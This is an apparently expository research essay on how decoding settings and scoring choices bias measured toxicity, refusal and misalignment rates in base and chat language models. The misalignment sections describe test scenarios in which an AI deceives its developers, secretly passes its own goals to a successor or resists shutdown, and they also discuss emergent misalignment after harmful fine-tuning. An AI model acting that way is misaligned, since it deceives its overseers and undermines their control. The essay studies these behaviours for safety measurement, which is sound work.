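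The toxicity score depends on the summary statistic, even when the texts are identical. In the study by Saglam and Kalogerias, GPT-2 Large had an average score of 0.50 and an expected maximum of 0.59 on the same three draws per prompt. The name of a statistic is not a reliable guide to what was measured. For example, it is unclear what Zhang and colleagues mean by "toxicity probability".

The claim that larger models are more toxic may also depend on the decoder. *LLaMA* found that toxicity increased with size under greedy decoding, as did *Llama 2* at temperature 0.1 and Jain and colleagues at temperature 0.7 in the Pythia models, up to about 2.8 billion parameters. At temperature 1 with nucleus sampling, Gehman and colleagues found almost no difference in toxicity between GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium on the prompts. Larger models might move toxic words into the head of the distribution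 without raising their total probability by as much. This is only a possibility, because the two GPT-2 models are small and close in size. Testing it would take plain samples from one family of models at several sizes.

### Truncation that the researcher did not choose

A run labelled "temperature 1" may still sample from a truncated distribution because of default settings in the software. Hugging Face's Transformers library, which Gehman and colleagues and many others used, has for years applied top-k sampling with $k=50$ by default when a user turns on sampling in its standard generation function. Setting the temperature to 1 doesn't switch this off, so the user also has to set top-k to 0.

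Garcés Arias and colleagues found that, on human-written text, top-k sampling with $k=50$ removed an average of 8% of the probability at each step. If that held independently at each of 20 steps, plain sampling would choose at least one token outside the top fifty in 81% of texts, while the default decoder would never choose one.

The Transformers default of $k=50$ may have affected some of the studies in the table. Surana and colleagues list their settings under the names that the Transformers function uses, and top-k is not among them. If they left it at the default, their decoder applied both $p=0.9$ and $k=50$, which cuts the nucleus to fifty tokens whenever it is larger. Gehman and colleagues do not list a $k$ for their main experiments either, but they wrote their own generation script for GPT-2, so the default may not have applied.

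The model's own configuration is a second source of hidden settings. Developers who publish a model on Hugging Face can include a file named `generation_config.json` with recommended sampling values, which Transformers loads as defaults. Since 2025, vLLM, a popular program for serving models, has also loaded them by default. If the file specifies temperature 0.6 and $p=0.9$, a researcher who sets only the temperature, to 1, still samples with $p=0.9$. Two base models run with the same command can therefore have different decoders because their developers recommended different values.

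Starting vLLM with the option `--generation-config vllm` makes it ignore the file. Setting temperature, top-k, top-p and any repetition penalty explicitly in every request is safer, since defaults can change between releases. Jain and colleagues, who used vLLM for many of their models, specified $p=1$.

### Changes in the scorer

Scores from different years may not match even when the texts and decoders are identical. Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, rescored RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023. The number of toxic prompts fell from 21,744 to 11,676, or by 46% (their text gives 49%), and the average score of the human continuations fell from 0.38 to 0.28. By comparison, in the experiment by Xu and colleagues, quadrupling $k$ changed GPT-2's average by about 0.02.

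Researchers often score new continuations with a newer version of the Perspective API but keep the 2020 labels for the prompts. Pozzobon and colleagues found that this makes models look less toxic than if both were scored with the same version. A likely reason is that the prompts the newer version still rates as toxic are the more extreme ones.

They also rescored stored outputs from HELM, a public comparison of 37 language models that was then about six months old. Rescoring changed the share of toxic texts for 13 models and 24 positions in the ranking. One OpenAI model, text-curie-001, moved from 35th place to 23rd when its share fell from 10.7% to 9.0%, although the model and decoder were the same.

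Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, criticise Google for retraining the scorer without version numbers or a change log. They also dispute Gehman and colleagues' assumption that its scores are ordinary probabilities. Google normalised the scores on a dataset that was half toxic. In a collection where only 4% of texts are toxic, a text scoring 0.3 would have about a 1.8% chance of being toxic, provided that the scores of toxic and harmless texts are each distributed as they were in Google's dataset. An average score of 0.106 therefore doesn't mean that 10.6% of continuations are toxic. The averages that Xu and colleagues reported for GPT-2 aren't continuation rates either, but they can still be used to compare decoders on the same prompts.

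Hartmann and colleagues add that the API scored only the first 501 characters of a text. That is roughly 125 tokens of English, so the API would not have scored most of a 512-token continuation.

Jigsaw, the Google unit behind the API, will keep it running only until December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Hartmann and colleagues have published the API's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets as a fixed reference, but nobody will be able to use the API to score a new model's output after that date. To compare an old model with a new one, researchers will then have to score both models' continuations with another tool, which they can do only if they kept the old continuations or can generate them again with the same settings.

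## Base models that refuse harmful requests under greedy decoding

Meta measured the toxicity of its first LLaMA models with greedy decoding. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) used it to study how often base models refuse harmful requests. Three base models, including one of those LLaMA models, refused about half of the requests on average. Researchers had commonly assumed that models learn to refuse only in post-training, which turns a base model into a chat model.

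### The experiment

Kissane and colleagues tested Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B, along with a chat version of each (Vicuna 7B for LLaMA 1). Each model wrote one greedy answer to each of 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark. An answer counted as a refusal if it began with a common phrase such as "I cannot", "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful requests and the chat models refused 90%. Both groups refused 3% of harmless requests.

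A base model only continues text, so the prompt has to make clear that an answer should follow. Qwen's base model worked with its chat version's template. Gemma's mostly repeated the instruction or produced nonsense, so the researchers relabelled the speakers "user" and "assistant". For LLaMA 1 they used similar labels but dropped Vicuna's usual introduction, because its description of a helpful and polite assistant could have influenced the base model's answers. They warn that small edits to a prompt can change a base model's output considerably, and they put little weight on the exact rates.

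Not all of the remaining 52% were harmful answers. LLaMA 1 sometimes just repeated the instruction, and Kissane and colleagues expected their phrase list to miss some refusals. Such lists can overcount or undercount refusals, as *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) found with two chat models. Matching opening phrases gave a refusal rate of 32.8% for GPT-5 mini, compared with 20.9% when a judge assessed the answers, because the model often opened with a refusal phrase and then answered. For Claude Opus 5, which refused in a more conversational style, phrase matching gave 7.0% and the judge 11.5%.

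### What a greedy rate counts

For prompt $i$, let $r_i$ be the model's own refusal rate, and let $g_i$ be 1 if the greedy answer is a refusal and 0 otherwise. Over $N$ prompts, the greedy rate $G$ and the model's own rate $R$ are

$$G=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}g_i \qquad\qquad R=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}r_i$$

The greedy rate is the share of prompts whose greedy answer is a refusal, while the model's own rate is an average probability.

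Suppose a model has one possible refusal and one possible answer for each of 100 prompts. If each refusal has a probability of 40%, greedy decoding always selects the answer, so the measured refusal rate is 0%. Raising that probability to 60% raises the measured rate to 100%.

Very different models could therefore produce the published 48%:

| Refusal probabilities on 100 prompts | Greedy rate | Model's own rate |
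|---|---|---|
| 51% on 48 prompts, 0% on 52 | 48% | 24% |
| 100% on 48 prompts, 0% on 52 | 48% | 48% |
| 100% on 48 prompts, 49% on 52 | 48% | 73% |

The range is even wider when both refusals and non-refusals can be worded in more than one way, as in the sixteen-word example. Suppose "I" has a probability of 20% and always leads to a refusal, while twenty other openings have a probability of 4% each and never do. If 48 of 100 prompts were like this and the model never refused the other 52, the refusal rate would be 48% under greedy decoding but just under 10% when sampling from the model's unmodified probabilities.

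Greedy decoding may overstate how often base models refuse. Refusals tend to begin with a few stock phrases, at least in chat models, while a base model can continue a request in many other ways, such as answering it, asking something else or changing the subject. But repeating the instruction is also a single, predictable continuation, and greedy decoding may choose it where plain sampling would sometimes give a refusal.

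*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) provides related evidence from small models fine-tuned on ordinary instructions. Versions of Llama-3.2-1B complied with slightly more of 440 unsafe requests at temperature 0.7 than under greedy decoding, but versions of Mistral-7B showed no clear difference. The runs at 0.7 also excluded improbable tokens, so they don't show how often the models would comply under plain sampling.

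### Training data, filtering and the prompt

One of several explanations proposed in the discussion under the post by Kissane and colleagues is that the training data contained transcripts of AI assistants. Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 were trained after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and web pages from that period contain its answers, including its refusals. Meta collected the web data for LLaMA 1 before then, yet the model still refused about half of the harmful requests. Its refusals were short and blunt, whereas Vicuna's were long and moralising. Leaked transcripts could explain the chat-like wording of the newer models, but they can't account for every refusal.

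Developers may also have caused the refusals by filtering the pretraining data or adding synthetic text. Google reports filtering Gemma 2's data to reduce unsafe content. Removing harmful answers would leave refusals as a larger share of the responses to harmful requests. Alibaba reports training Qwen2, the successor to Qwen 1.5, partly on instructions and on text written by earlier Qwen models. Commenters suspected the same of Qwen 1.5, and Kissane and colleagues added the lack of information about both models' training data to their list of limitations.

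Filtering and synthetic data may matter more for recent models. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) reports that Qwen, LLaMA and Ministral base models refused 97.5%, 47.5% and 29.5% of 200 harmful requests, respectively, and suggests safety-oriented pretraining data as a possible reason.

The prompt may also make refusals more likely. It labels the next speaker as an assistant, and assistants in human writing often decline to do harmful things. One commenter remarked that a base model would probably predict fewer scruples from a "henchman".

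In a test of Pythia 12B reported in the same discussion, the model refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt had only the labels "User" and "Assistant". When Vicuna's introduction was added, it refused all of them, often with replies that it did not understand or could not help. Pythia's training text is public, and a commenter who searched it for refusals of this kind found none.

These explanations concern why a model gives refusals the probability it does. Greedy decoding can't produce a refusal that the model gives no probability, but it can make a weak cause look strong. If a few leaked transcripts raised the probability of "I'm sorry" to 15%, and no other opening exceeded 10%, the model would refuse every time under greedy decoding, as if it had gone through extensive safety training.

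Greedy decoding could exaggerate the effect of the prompt in the same way. If each request had only one possible refusal and one possible answer, an introduction that raised the probability of refusal from 45% to 55% on 87 of 100 prompts would move the greedy rate from 13% to 100%. A rise from 5% to 95% on those prompts would produce the same change in the greedy rate. Pythia's greedy rate is lower than LLaMA 1's, but its average probability of refusal may not be.

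The difference between harmful and harmless requests is harder to attribute to the decoder. Under greedy decoding, the base models refused 48% of harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones. They would have refused both about equally often if their probabilities had been alike for both, so they must respond to something that distinguishes the two sets. It is unknown how much their underlying refusal probabilities differ. The decoder also can't be the reason LLaMA 1 and Vicuna refused in such different styles, because both used greedy decoding.

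### Unequal distortion of base and chat models

The comparison of 48% with 90% looks fair because both groups used the same decoder. But greedy decoding may distort the two figures by different amounts. With one refusal and one answer per request, the error on a prompt is

$$|g_i-r_i|=\min(r_i,\,1-r_i)$$

The more a model concentrates its probability on one response, the less greedy decoding changes its refusal rate. If a chat model refuses a request with 98% probability, greedy decoding raises this to 100%, an error of 2 points. If a base model refuses with 55% probability, the error is 45 points.

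Several studies have found that post-training concentrates a model's probability on fewer tokens. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured the effective number of plausible next tokens, calculated from the average entropy per token. Chat models typically had two to five times fewer than their base models. At the start of a response the gap could be about tenfold, with 12 plausible tokens in a base model and 1.2 in a chat model. A refusal usually depends on those first few tokens, so the gap there may be more relevant to refusals than the average over whole texts. However, the prompts in the study were not harmful requests, and the researchers used nucleus sampling at $p=0.9$, which lowers the number of plausible tokens in both kinds of model.

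Yang and colleagues also tested how much the decoder affects accuracy on science and mathematics questions. They compared temperature 0.6 and $p=0.9$ with plain sampling:

| Model | Temperature 0.6, p = 0.9 | Plain sampling | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B, base | 78.0% | 63.5% | 18.6% |
| Llama-3-70B, chat | 78.5% | 75.9% | 3.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 54.0% | 37.0% | 31.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, chat | 63.0% | 50.5% | 19.8% |

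At the first setting, the two 70B models look equally accurate, but under plain sampling their accuracy differs by more than 12 points. The base model lost more accuracy at both sizes, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks in the table. If the margins printed with the scores are standard errors from independent runs, the base model's extra loss is about 1.7 standard errors at 70B and less than half of one at 8B. Yang and colleagues say that chat models drop by less than 10%, but this is not true of the smaller one.

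In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) asked Llama-3.1 models for a random whole number from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 answers from each. The base models spread their answers fairly evenly, though 7 was the most common. The chat versions strongly favoured 7, and Meta's own chat version gave it most of the time. An experimenter who took only the most common answer would report 7 for both kinds of model, which describes Meta's chat version fairly well but hides the spread of the base model's answers.

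In rock-paper-scissors, West and Potts sampled from the full distribution at temperature 1. The base models' most probable move typically had a probability of about one half, so greedy decoding would have discarded about half of the probability in a typical round. Meta's 70B chat model became almost completely predictable in some rounds.

#### How steady chat models' refusals are

*Refusal-Gated Decoding* directly measured refusals under different decoding settings in seven chat models. On average, 92% of greedy refusals were still refusals when sampled at temperature 2. But 14.5% to 38% of the prompts that a model refused under greedy decoding produced at least one coherent non-refusal in ten samples.

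Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave four chat models 876 harmful prompts, running each five times at each of four temperatures. A judge sorted the answers into refusal, partial compliance and full compliance. At temperature 1, the label changed between runs on 13% to 24% of prompts, depending on the model. At temperature 0 it still changed on 5% to 12%, which Larsen attributes to small numerical differences in the hardware and to inconsistent judging. Most prompts gave the same result every time, so greedy decoding should distort a chat model's refusal rate only modestly.

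If the chat models' 90% is accurate and the base models have one refusal and one answer per request, the base models' rate could be anywhere from about 24% to 74%. The true gap between the two groups could then be anywhere from 16 to 66 points, compared with the published 42.

#### More than a change of temperature

Post-training does more than concentrate probability. Lowering a base model's temperature doesn't change its greedy answers, because temperature never changes the ranking of the tokens. The rise in the refusal rate from 48% to 90% means the greedy answer changed from a non-refusal to a refusal on at least 42% of the requests, averaged over the three pairs. Different prompt templates may account for some of these changes in Gemma and LLaMA, but the two Qwen models used the same template.

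Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, also concluded that greater determinism could not fully explain why post-trained models predict human behaviour less well. They used data from behavioural experiments on about 208,000 people and measured the probability each model gave to the participants' actual responses, so their result does not depend on a decoder. Base models predicted the responses better than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison. Greater determinism alone would have left the models' most probable answers unchanged, but post-training changed how often those answers matched people's responses.

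Raising a chat model's temperature does not recover the base model's output distribution. West and Potts raised it until the chat models' next-token distributions were at least as spread out as the base model's. The numbers the chat models generated were still less evenly distributed than the base model's, and much of the added randomness produced invalid answers. Researchers therefore have to sample the base model itself to learn its refusal rate.

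### A rerun with plain sampling

There appears to be no published refusal rate for a base model under plain sampling. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, used a similar list of opening phrases on 100 harmful requests and found that the base version of Llama 3.1 8B refused 21%, compared with 98% for the chat version. This confirms a large gap between the base and chat versions of another model, but does not show how often the base model would refuse under plain sampling.

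A rerun could use the same three pairs of models, the same prompts and the same 100 harmful requests, along with 100 harmless ones. For each prompt, the experimenter would keep the greedy answer and draw 100 plain samples of up to 128 tokens. With 100 samples, the standard error of the refusal rate is at most 5 points for a single prompt and 0.5 points for the average over the 100 prompts. Ten samples per prompt would be enough to estimate the average, with a standard error of at most 1.6 points, but too few to estimate the rates for individual prompts precisely.

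A judge who does not know which decoder produced each answer should sort the answers into refusals, claims of inability, harmful answers and everything else. The last class is needed because plain samples from a base model may drift off the subject. Matching answers against a list of opening phrases should be used only for comparison with the original study. Greedy decoding favours the stock phrases on the list, while plain sampling produces more varied refusals that the list may miss, so a fall in the measured refusal rate could come from the phrase matching instead of the decoder.

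Checking greedy refusal rates against next-token probabilities takes little compute. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) estimates a chat model's chance of refusing by adding up the probabilities of first tokens that typically open a refusal. In a base model, a word such as "I" could just as well begin a harmful answer or an anecdote, so the sum could overestimate the chance of refusal.

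To test the prompt's influence, the experimenter could repeat the run with neutral names in place of "assistant", and sample from Pythia 12B's unmodified probabilities with and without Vicuna's introduction. If the introduction raised the sampled refusal rate only from 45% to 55%, greedy decoding would account for most of the jump from 13% to 100%. If it raised the rate from 10% to 95%, the introduction would have changed the model's probabilities almost as much as the greedy rates suggest.

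For the three original base models, an average refusal rate under sampling well below 48% would mean that greedy decoding had overstated their tendency to refuse, and an average well above 48% would mean that it had understated it. Errors on different prompts could also cancel out and leave the average close to 48%, so the rates for individual prompts matter too. If most are near 0% or 100%, greedy decoding described these models well. If many are between 30% and 70%, greedy decoding made the models appear to refuse some prompts consistently and comply with others consistently, when their responses to both varied.

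## Misalignment rates read from the most probable answer

Researchers can also test a base model without having it write an answer, by listing the possible answers in the prompt and comparing the probabilities the model gives them. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) used such a test in *Alignment Pretraining* to study whether training text about misbehaving AI systems makes a model more likely to be misaligned. Misalignment here means AI behaviour that goes against what developers intend, such as deceiving them or resisting shutdown.

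### The experiment

Tice and colleagues compared base models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. The unfiltered model's training text included whatever the web contained about AI. For the filtered model, they used a list of terms to find documents about AI, roughly 9% of the pretraining text, and replaced them with other documents from the same collection. Two more models were trained on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. In one model's synthetic documents, AI systems choose misaligned actions, and in the other's they choose aligned ones.

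The test consists of 4,174 scenarios written by Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic chat model. Each offers one aligned and one misaligned action. In one, an AI designing its successor can give it the developers' goals or secretly pass on its own. Claude based 2,671 of the scenarios on articles, essays and podcasts about AI safety, and the other 1,503 on a textbook. The synthetic documents describe situations like those in the first group, but Tice and colleagues wrote none for the textbook scenarios.

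The researchers put each question to the models in eight forms, using four layouts with the two actions in both orders. Every prompt ended with "Answer: (", so the next token should be A or B. The last stage of training had included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions to make the models familiar with this format.

These are the rates of misaligned choices:

| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
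|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, with misalignment text added | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, with alignment text added | 9% | 6% |

The standard errors are at most 2 points, but they reflect only the variation between the eight prompts. Tice and colleagues could not afford to repeat the training with different random seeds, so it is unknown how much the rates would vary between training runs.

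### Top letter or average probability

Tice and colleagues also gave the models a personality test with four options per question and took the letter with the highest log-probability as the answer. They do not state the rule for the main test. They write that models "select" an action, and they describe order bias as the proportion of times a model responds with A or B, which suggests that they counted the most probable letter as the answer there too. But their plot of order bias in the base models is titled "probability mass on first option", while the matching plot for the chat versions refers to the first option "selected". They may therefore have averaged the probabilities for the base models.

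Picking the more probable letter is the same as greedy decoding of a single token, as long as no other token is more probable than both letters. Under this rule, 45% means that the misaligned letter was more probable in 45% of question-prompt combinations. If Tice and colleagues averaged probabilities instead, 45% is the mean probability of the misaligned letter. Plain sampling would give the same rate if the model always answered A or B.

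The top-letter rate and the average probability can be far apart, as with the greedy refusal rates. If the top-letter rate is 45%, the average probability can be anywhere from about 23% to 73%, and if the average is 45%, the top-letter rate can be anywhere from 0% to 90%.

The order of the options can change the top-letter rate while leaving the average probability almost unchanged. Suppose a model gives the misaligned action a probability of 45% on every question, whichever letter it has. The top-letter rate is then 0%. Now suppose that listing an action first multiplies its odds by 1.5 and listing it second divides them by 1.5. The misaligned action then has a probability of 55% when it comes first and 35% when it comes second. If it comes first on half the questions, the top-letter rate rises to 50%, while the average probability stays at 45%.

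Under the top-letter rule, a question counts as 50% whenever the model's preference for a position outweighs its preference for an action. Averaging probabilities weakens this effect, but a very strong order bias still pulls the score toward 50%. Tice and colleagues report that the unfiltered model had the largest order bias of their base models. Some of the gap between its 45% and the filtered model's 31% could therefore come from order bias rather than from how the models predict an AI will behave.

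A model that cannot tell the two actions apart also scores 50% under both rules. The unfiltered model's 45% is close to that, so it is poor evidence that the model leans toward misbehaviour in nearly half of all situations. The 51% after adding misalignment text is even closer. However, the models that Tice and colleagues gave the misalignment text only late in training chose the misaligned action on 67% and 74% of the article questions, depending on the stage, and guessing or order bias could not have produced rates that high.

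Tice and colleagues have released their models and questions, so others could settle the matter by recording the probabilities of both letters for every prompt. They could then report the misaligned letter's average probability next to the share of prompts on which it is the more probable of the two, along with any probability that falls on other tokens.

### Choices in scoring fixed answers

Reading the probability of each letter directly from the model avoids sampling noise, so repeated runs give the same figure. This helps most with individual questions. It matters much less for the average over the test, because sampling one letter for each of the 21,368 combinations of article question and prompt would give a standard error of at most about 0.3 points.

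The experimenter can score the letter that labels each option, or leave out the letters and compute the probability of each answer's full text. A letter stands for a whole option, so different wordings of the same action don't divide the probability between them. But a letter's score also depends on how well the model handles multiple-choice questions, which is a concern with small base models.

Longer answers tend to have lower probabilities, so researchers comparing full answers often divide each log-probability by the number of tokens. This correction can reverse which answer ranks higher. Suppose the aligned answer has 20 tokens with a probability of 0.5 each, and the misaligned answer has 30 tokens with a probability of 0.55 each. The aligned answer is about 59 times as probable as a whole, but the misaligned one has the higher average per token. That average does not correspond to any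 sampling rate, so only the whole-answer probabilities show how often plain sampling would produce each text.

Brazilek and Dunn (2026), in *Assert, don't describe*, largely avoided the problem by writing pairs of answers to 50 questions about animal welfare that differed in length by little more than one token on average. In each pair, one answer favours the animals, and the other acknowledges the concern but reaches a different conclusion in much the same vocabulary. They tested two base models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, before any fine-tuning. Both models gave the pro-welfare answer a higher score on 48 of the 50 questions, so their win rates were identical, but the average difference in log-probability per token was 0.774 for Llama and 0.594 for Mistral. Brazilek and Dunn used this difference as their main measure because the win rate had almost no room to rise.

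Such a preference is weak evidence of the model's own rate for pro-welfare answers. With two answers of 20 tokens each, a difference of 0.774 per token makes one about five million times as probable as the other. But that ratio compares only two particular wordings, either of which the model would almost never produce exactly, while the rate covers all the other wordings too.

### Preferred answers and free text

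Two 2026 studies of emergent misalignment measured preferences between fixed answers as well as misalignment in free text. Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful examples makes it misbehave on unrelated subjects. The studies show that the two measures can disagree, but both used chat models with further fine-tuning, so they don't show how much the measures would disagree in a base model.

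Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports. For each of nine test prompts, they subtracted the log-probability per token of one aligned answer from that of one misaligned answer. They also drew 16 plain samples per prompt and had another model judge them.

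| Fine-tuning data | Average margin per token | Prompts where the misaligned answer wins | Misaligned samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | −0.009 | 4 of 9 | 38.9% |
| Financial advice | 0.013 | 3 of 9 | 50.7% |
| Extreme sports | −0.022 | 3 of 9 | 41.7% |

The average margins are all close to zero, and two of them slightly favour the aligned answers, yet between 39% and 51% of the samples were misaligned. The model trained on financial advice produced the most misaligned samples, but the medical model looks worse by number of wins. With only nine prompts, a single one changes the win rate by 11 points, so this difference in ranking could be chance. Even with more prompts, an average margin of zero wouldn't imply any particular rate of misaligned text. Haseeb and Tahir caution that their preference measure does not directly estimate misalignment in generated text.

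Free text can also be neither an aligned nor a misaligned answer, whereas a forced choice divides all the probability between the two. To count as misaligned, a sample had to score at least 70 out of 100 for coherence, and between 18% and 24% of the samples scored lower. Among the coherent samples, the misaligned shares were 51%, 62% and 53%. Base models would probably produce more text that is neither aligned nor misaligned.

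All of the fixed answers came from the medical model, and Haseeb and Tahir note that this may favour its way of writing. Another model could be just as misaligned but give these answers a low probability because it would phrase its advice differently.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) compares fine-tuning Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on insecure code with fine-tuning it on the same code presented as teaching material. Earlier research had found that the insecure code causes broad misalignment and the teaching version mostly does not. Using pairs of answers matched in length, Nadaf calculated how the first training step would move the margin between misaligned and aligned answers. The insecure code pushed the margin further toward the misaligned answers than the teaching version did in 69% of 75 groups of prompts, but the difference was only about 7% of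 the push they shared.

The free text did not show this difference. After training, 1.8% to 5.2% of the answers from models trained on insecure code were misaligned, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for the teaching version, so the order was, if anything, reversed. The two results don't contradict each other outright, because one describes the first step of training and the other the finished models. But in this case the margin did not correctly predict which models would write more misaligned text.

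The free-text measure may be partly at fault. Nadaf's judge used only about ten different alignment scores, so a rate based on a cutoff of 30 mostly reflected how often the judge gave one particular score. A threshold can therefore distort a rate even when the samples come from the model's unmodified probabilities.

The margin can also mislead, because it rises not only when the misaligned answer becomes more probable but also when the aligned answer becomes less probable for some unrelated reason. It can even rise while both answers become less probable. Nadaf therefore reported the misaligned half of the margin separately where possible.

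#### A larger model trained on the same documents

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, comes closer to the experiment by Tice and colleagues. OpenAI took a pretrained model about the size of its o4-mini and trained one copy on the synthetic alignment documents and another on the misalignment documents. A third copy received neither. All three then received reasoning training but no safety training.

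The three models ranked in the expected order on the multiple-choice questions, with smaller differences than Tice and colleagues had found. The two copies trained on synthetic documents scored about the same on five of the seven tests based on chat responses. On one of the other two, which measured concern for people's long-term well-being, the copy trained on misalignment documents did better. The three models had similar average scores in tests where they acted as agents.

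OpenAI's explanation is that the effect fades as the tests become less like the training documents. The answer format could also contribute, since the chat and agent tests differ from the multiple-choice test in both format and similarity to the training documents. An experimenter could separate these two factors by presenting the multiple-choice scenarios without the options and letting the models answer in their own words. These models had also undergone reasoning training and reasoned before choosing an option, so even their multiple-choice scores can't be compared with a base model's letter probabilities.

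There is some evidence that multiple-choice scores track free-text answers when the change is large. After Tice and colleagues fine-tuned chat versions of their models on harmful advice, the models gave misaligned answers to open questions and also chose misaligned options substantially more often on the multiple-choice test. Adding alignment text during pretraining had lowered the rate of misaligned multiple-choice answers before this fine-tuning, but it gave no consistent protection against misaligned free text afterward.

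### The gap between 45% and 9%

Tice and colleagues tested all their base models in the same way, with the same questions and the same eight prompts, so the gap between 45% and 9% must come from a difference between the models rather than a change of decoder.

If the misalignment rates of 45% and 9% come from the top-letter rule, the underlying shift in probability could be much smaller than 36 points, for the same reason as with greedy refusal rates. Suppose the log-odds of the misaligned letter are normally distributed across questions with a standard deviation of 1. The average probabilities would then be about 47% and 25%, a gap of 22 points.

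Order bias cannot explain the gap, even under the top-letter rule. Each question in a given layout counts as 0%, 50% or 100%, depending on whether the misaligned action wins in neither order, one order or both. To average 9%, the model with added alignment text must have preferred the aligned action in both orders on at least 82% of questions. The unfiltered model, which averaged 45%, can have done so on at most 55%. The alignment text therefore made the model choose the aligned action more consistently, whichever letter it had.

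The effect of filtering is less certain. The filtered model's rate of 31% means that it chose the aligned action in both orders in 38% to 69% of cases, while the range for the unfiltered model is 10% to 55%. These ranges overlap, so under the top-letter rule a difference in order bias could explain the whole gap between the two models.

If Tice and colleagues averaged probabilities instead, the alignment text lowered the average probability of the misaligned letter by the full 36 points. An average of 9% would also mean that the misaligned letter was more probable in at most 18% of cases. Under either rule, the model with added alignment text gave the aligned action the higher probability in most cases.

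The effect on the article questions could partly reflect close similarity between training and test, since the added text contained about 2,800 documents per question in which an AI chose the aligned action. But the rate also fell from 40% to 6% on the textbook questions, which had no such documents. Those questions used the same two-option format, so the size of the effect on what the base models would write in their own words is unknown.

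## Searching for the most probable continuation

Tice and colleagues compared the probabilities of two answers they had written into the prompt, whereas a search procedure looks for the most probable text among all those a model could write. A continuation rate counted from search results can be far from the model's own rate, because the most probable text may be unlike nearly everything else the model produces.

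### Beam search and the likeliest of several samples

Beam search with a width of 10 tries every token in the vocabulary after each of ten partial texts and keeps the ten most probable results. Texts that have reached an end-of-text token are ranked with the others but not extended, and the search stops when the most probable text in the beam is finished. Beam search with a width of 1 is greedy decoding. Wider beams can still miss the most probable text, because its opening words may be too improbable to stay in the beam.

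A simpler method draws $N$ complete samples and keeps the one with the highest probability. Zenn and Geiping (2026) note in *When are likely answers right?* that this also approaches the most probable text as $N$ grows. They add that the beam search in vLLM divides a text's log-probability by its length, so two programs that offer beam search can return different texts.

Aboulalaâ uses a biased coin to explain why the most probable text can be atypical. Suppose the coin lands heads 90% of the time. Over 100 tosses, the most probable sequence is all heads, but it comes up about once in 38,000 attempts. A typical sequence has about ten tails. Any one sequence with ten tails is far less probable than all heads, but there are about 17 trillion such sequences. If each toss stood for a sentence and tails for a threat, a perfect search would return a text with no threats, while plain sampling would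 typically return texts with about ten.

### Empty translations

The clearest measurements come from machine translation. Like a base model, a translation model assigns probabilities to text token by token, but its prompt is a sentence in another language.

Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found the most probable translation of each of 2,169 English news sentences into German. Their exact search relies on the fact that every added token lowers the probability of a text. Once the search has found one complete translation, it can drop any partial translation that is already less probable. They compared the results with those of greedy decoding and beam search, using BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with a human translation:

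| Search | BLEU | Most probable translation missed | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, width 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half of the sentences, the most probable translation was empty. Beam search avoided empty translations only because it failed to find the most probable one. Even with a beam width of 100, it missed the most probable translation for 53.6% of the sentences.

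An empty translation needs only one token, the one that ends the text. Suppose a good translation has 20 tokens with a probability of 0.6 each. Its total probability is $0.6^{20}$, or about 1 in 27,000. If the model gives the end-of-text token a probability of 1 in 10,000 at the start, the empty translation is more probable than the good one, although plain sampling would produce it only about once in 10,000 attempts. Longer translations tend to have lower total probabilities, and for source sentences of more than 40 tokens the most probable translation was almost always empty.

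In three other models, the empty translation was also the most probable one for 26% to 48% of the sentences. Forbidding very short translations did not solve the problem, because many of the most probable translations were then only slightly longer than the minimum. Dividing the log-probability by the length gave translations of about the right length. However, exact search with this correction scored 36.4 on a subset of the sentences, slightly below the 37.0 of ordinary beam search.

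When an experiment gives every continuation the same number of tokens, a search for the base model's most probable continuation can't return an empty text. The most probable text of that length can still be atypical, as in the coin example.

### How rare the most probable translation is

In *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, Eikema and Aziz (2020) argue that the most probable translation is a poor basis for judging a model. They translated between English and German, Sinhala or Nepali, drawing 1,000 plain samples for each source sentence. Their English–German model had the same architecture as Stahlberg and Byrne's and nearly the same training data.

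Depending on the languages and the test set, 3% to 33% of the sentences had at least one empty translation among their 1,000 samples. Those sentences had only 1.2 empty translations on average, so at most about 0.04% of all samples were empty. In a similar model, exact search had returned an empty translation for 51.8% of the sentences, and beam search had returned none. If human translators never leave a sentence blank, the 0.04% is a model error, but a very small one that exact search magnifies more than a thousandfold.

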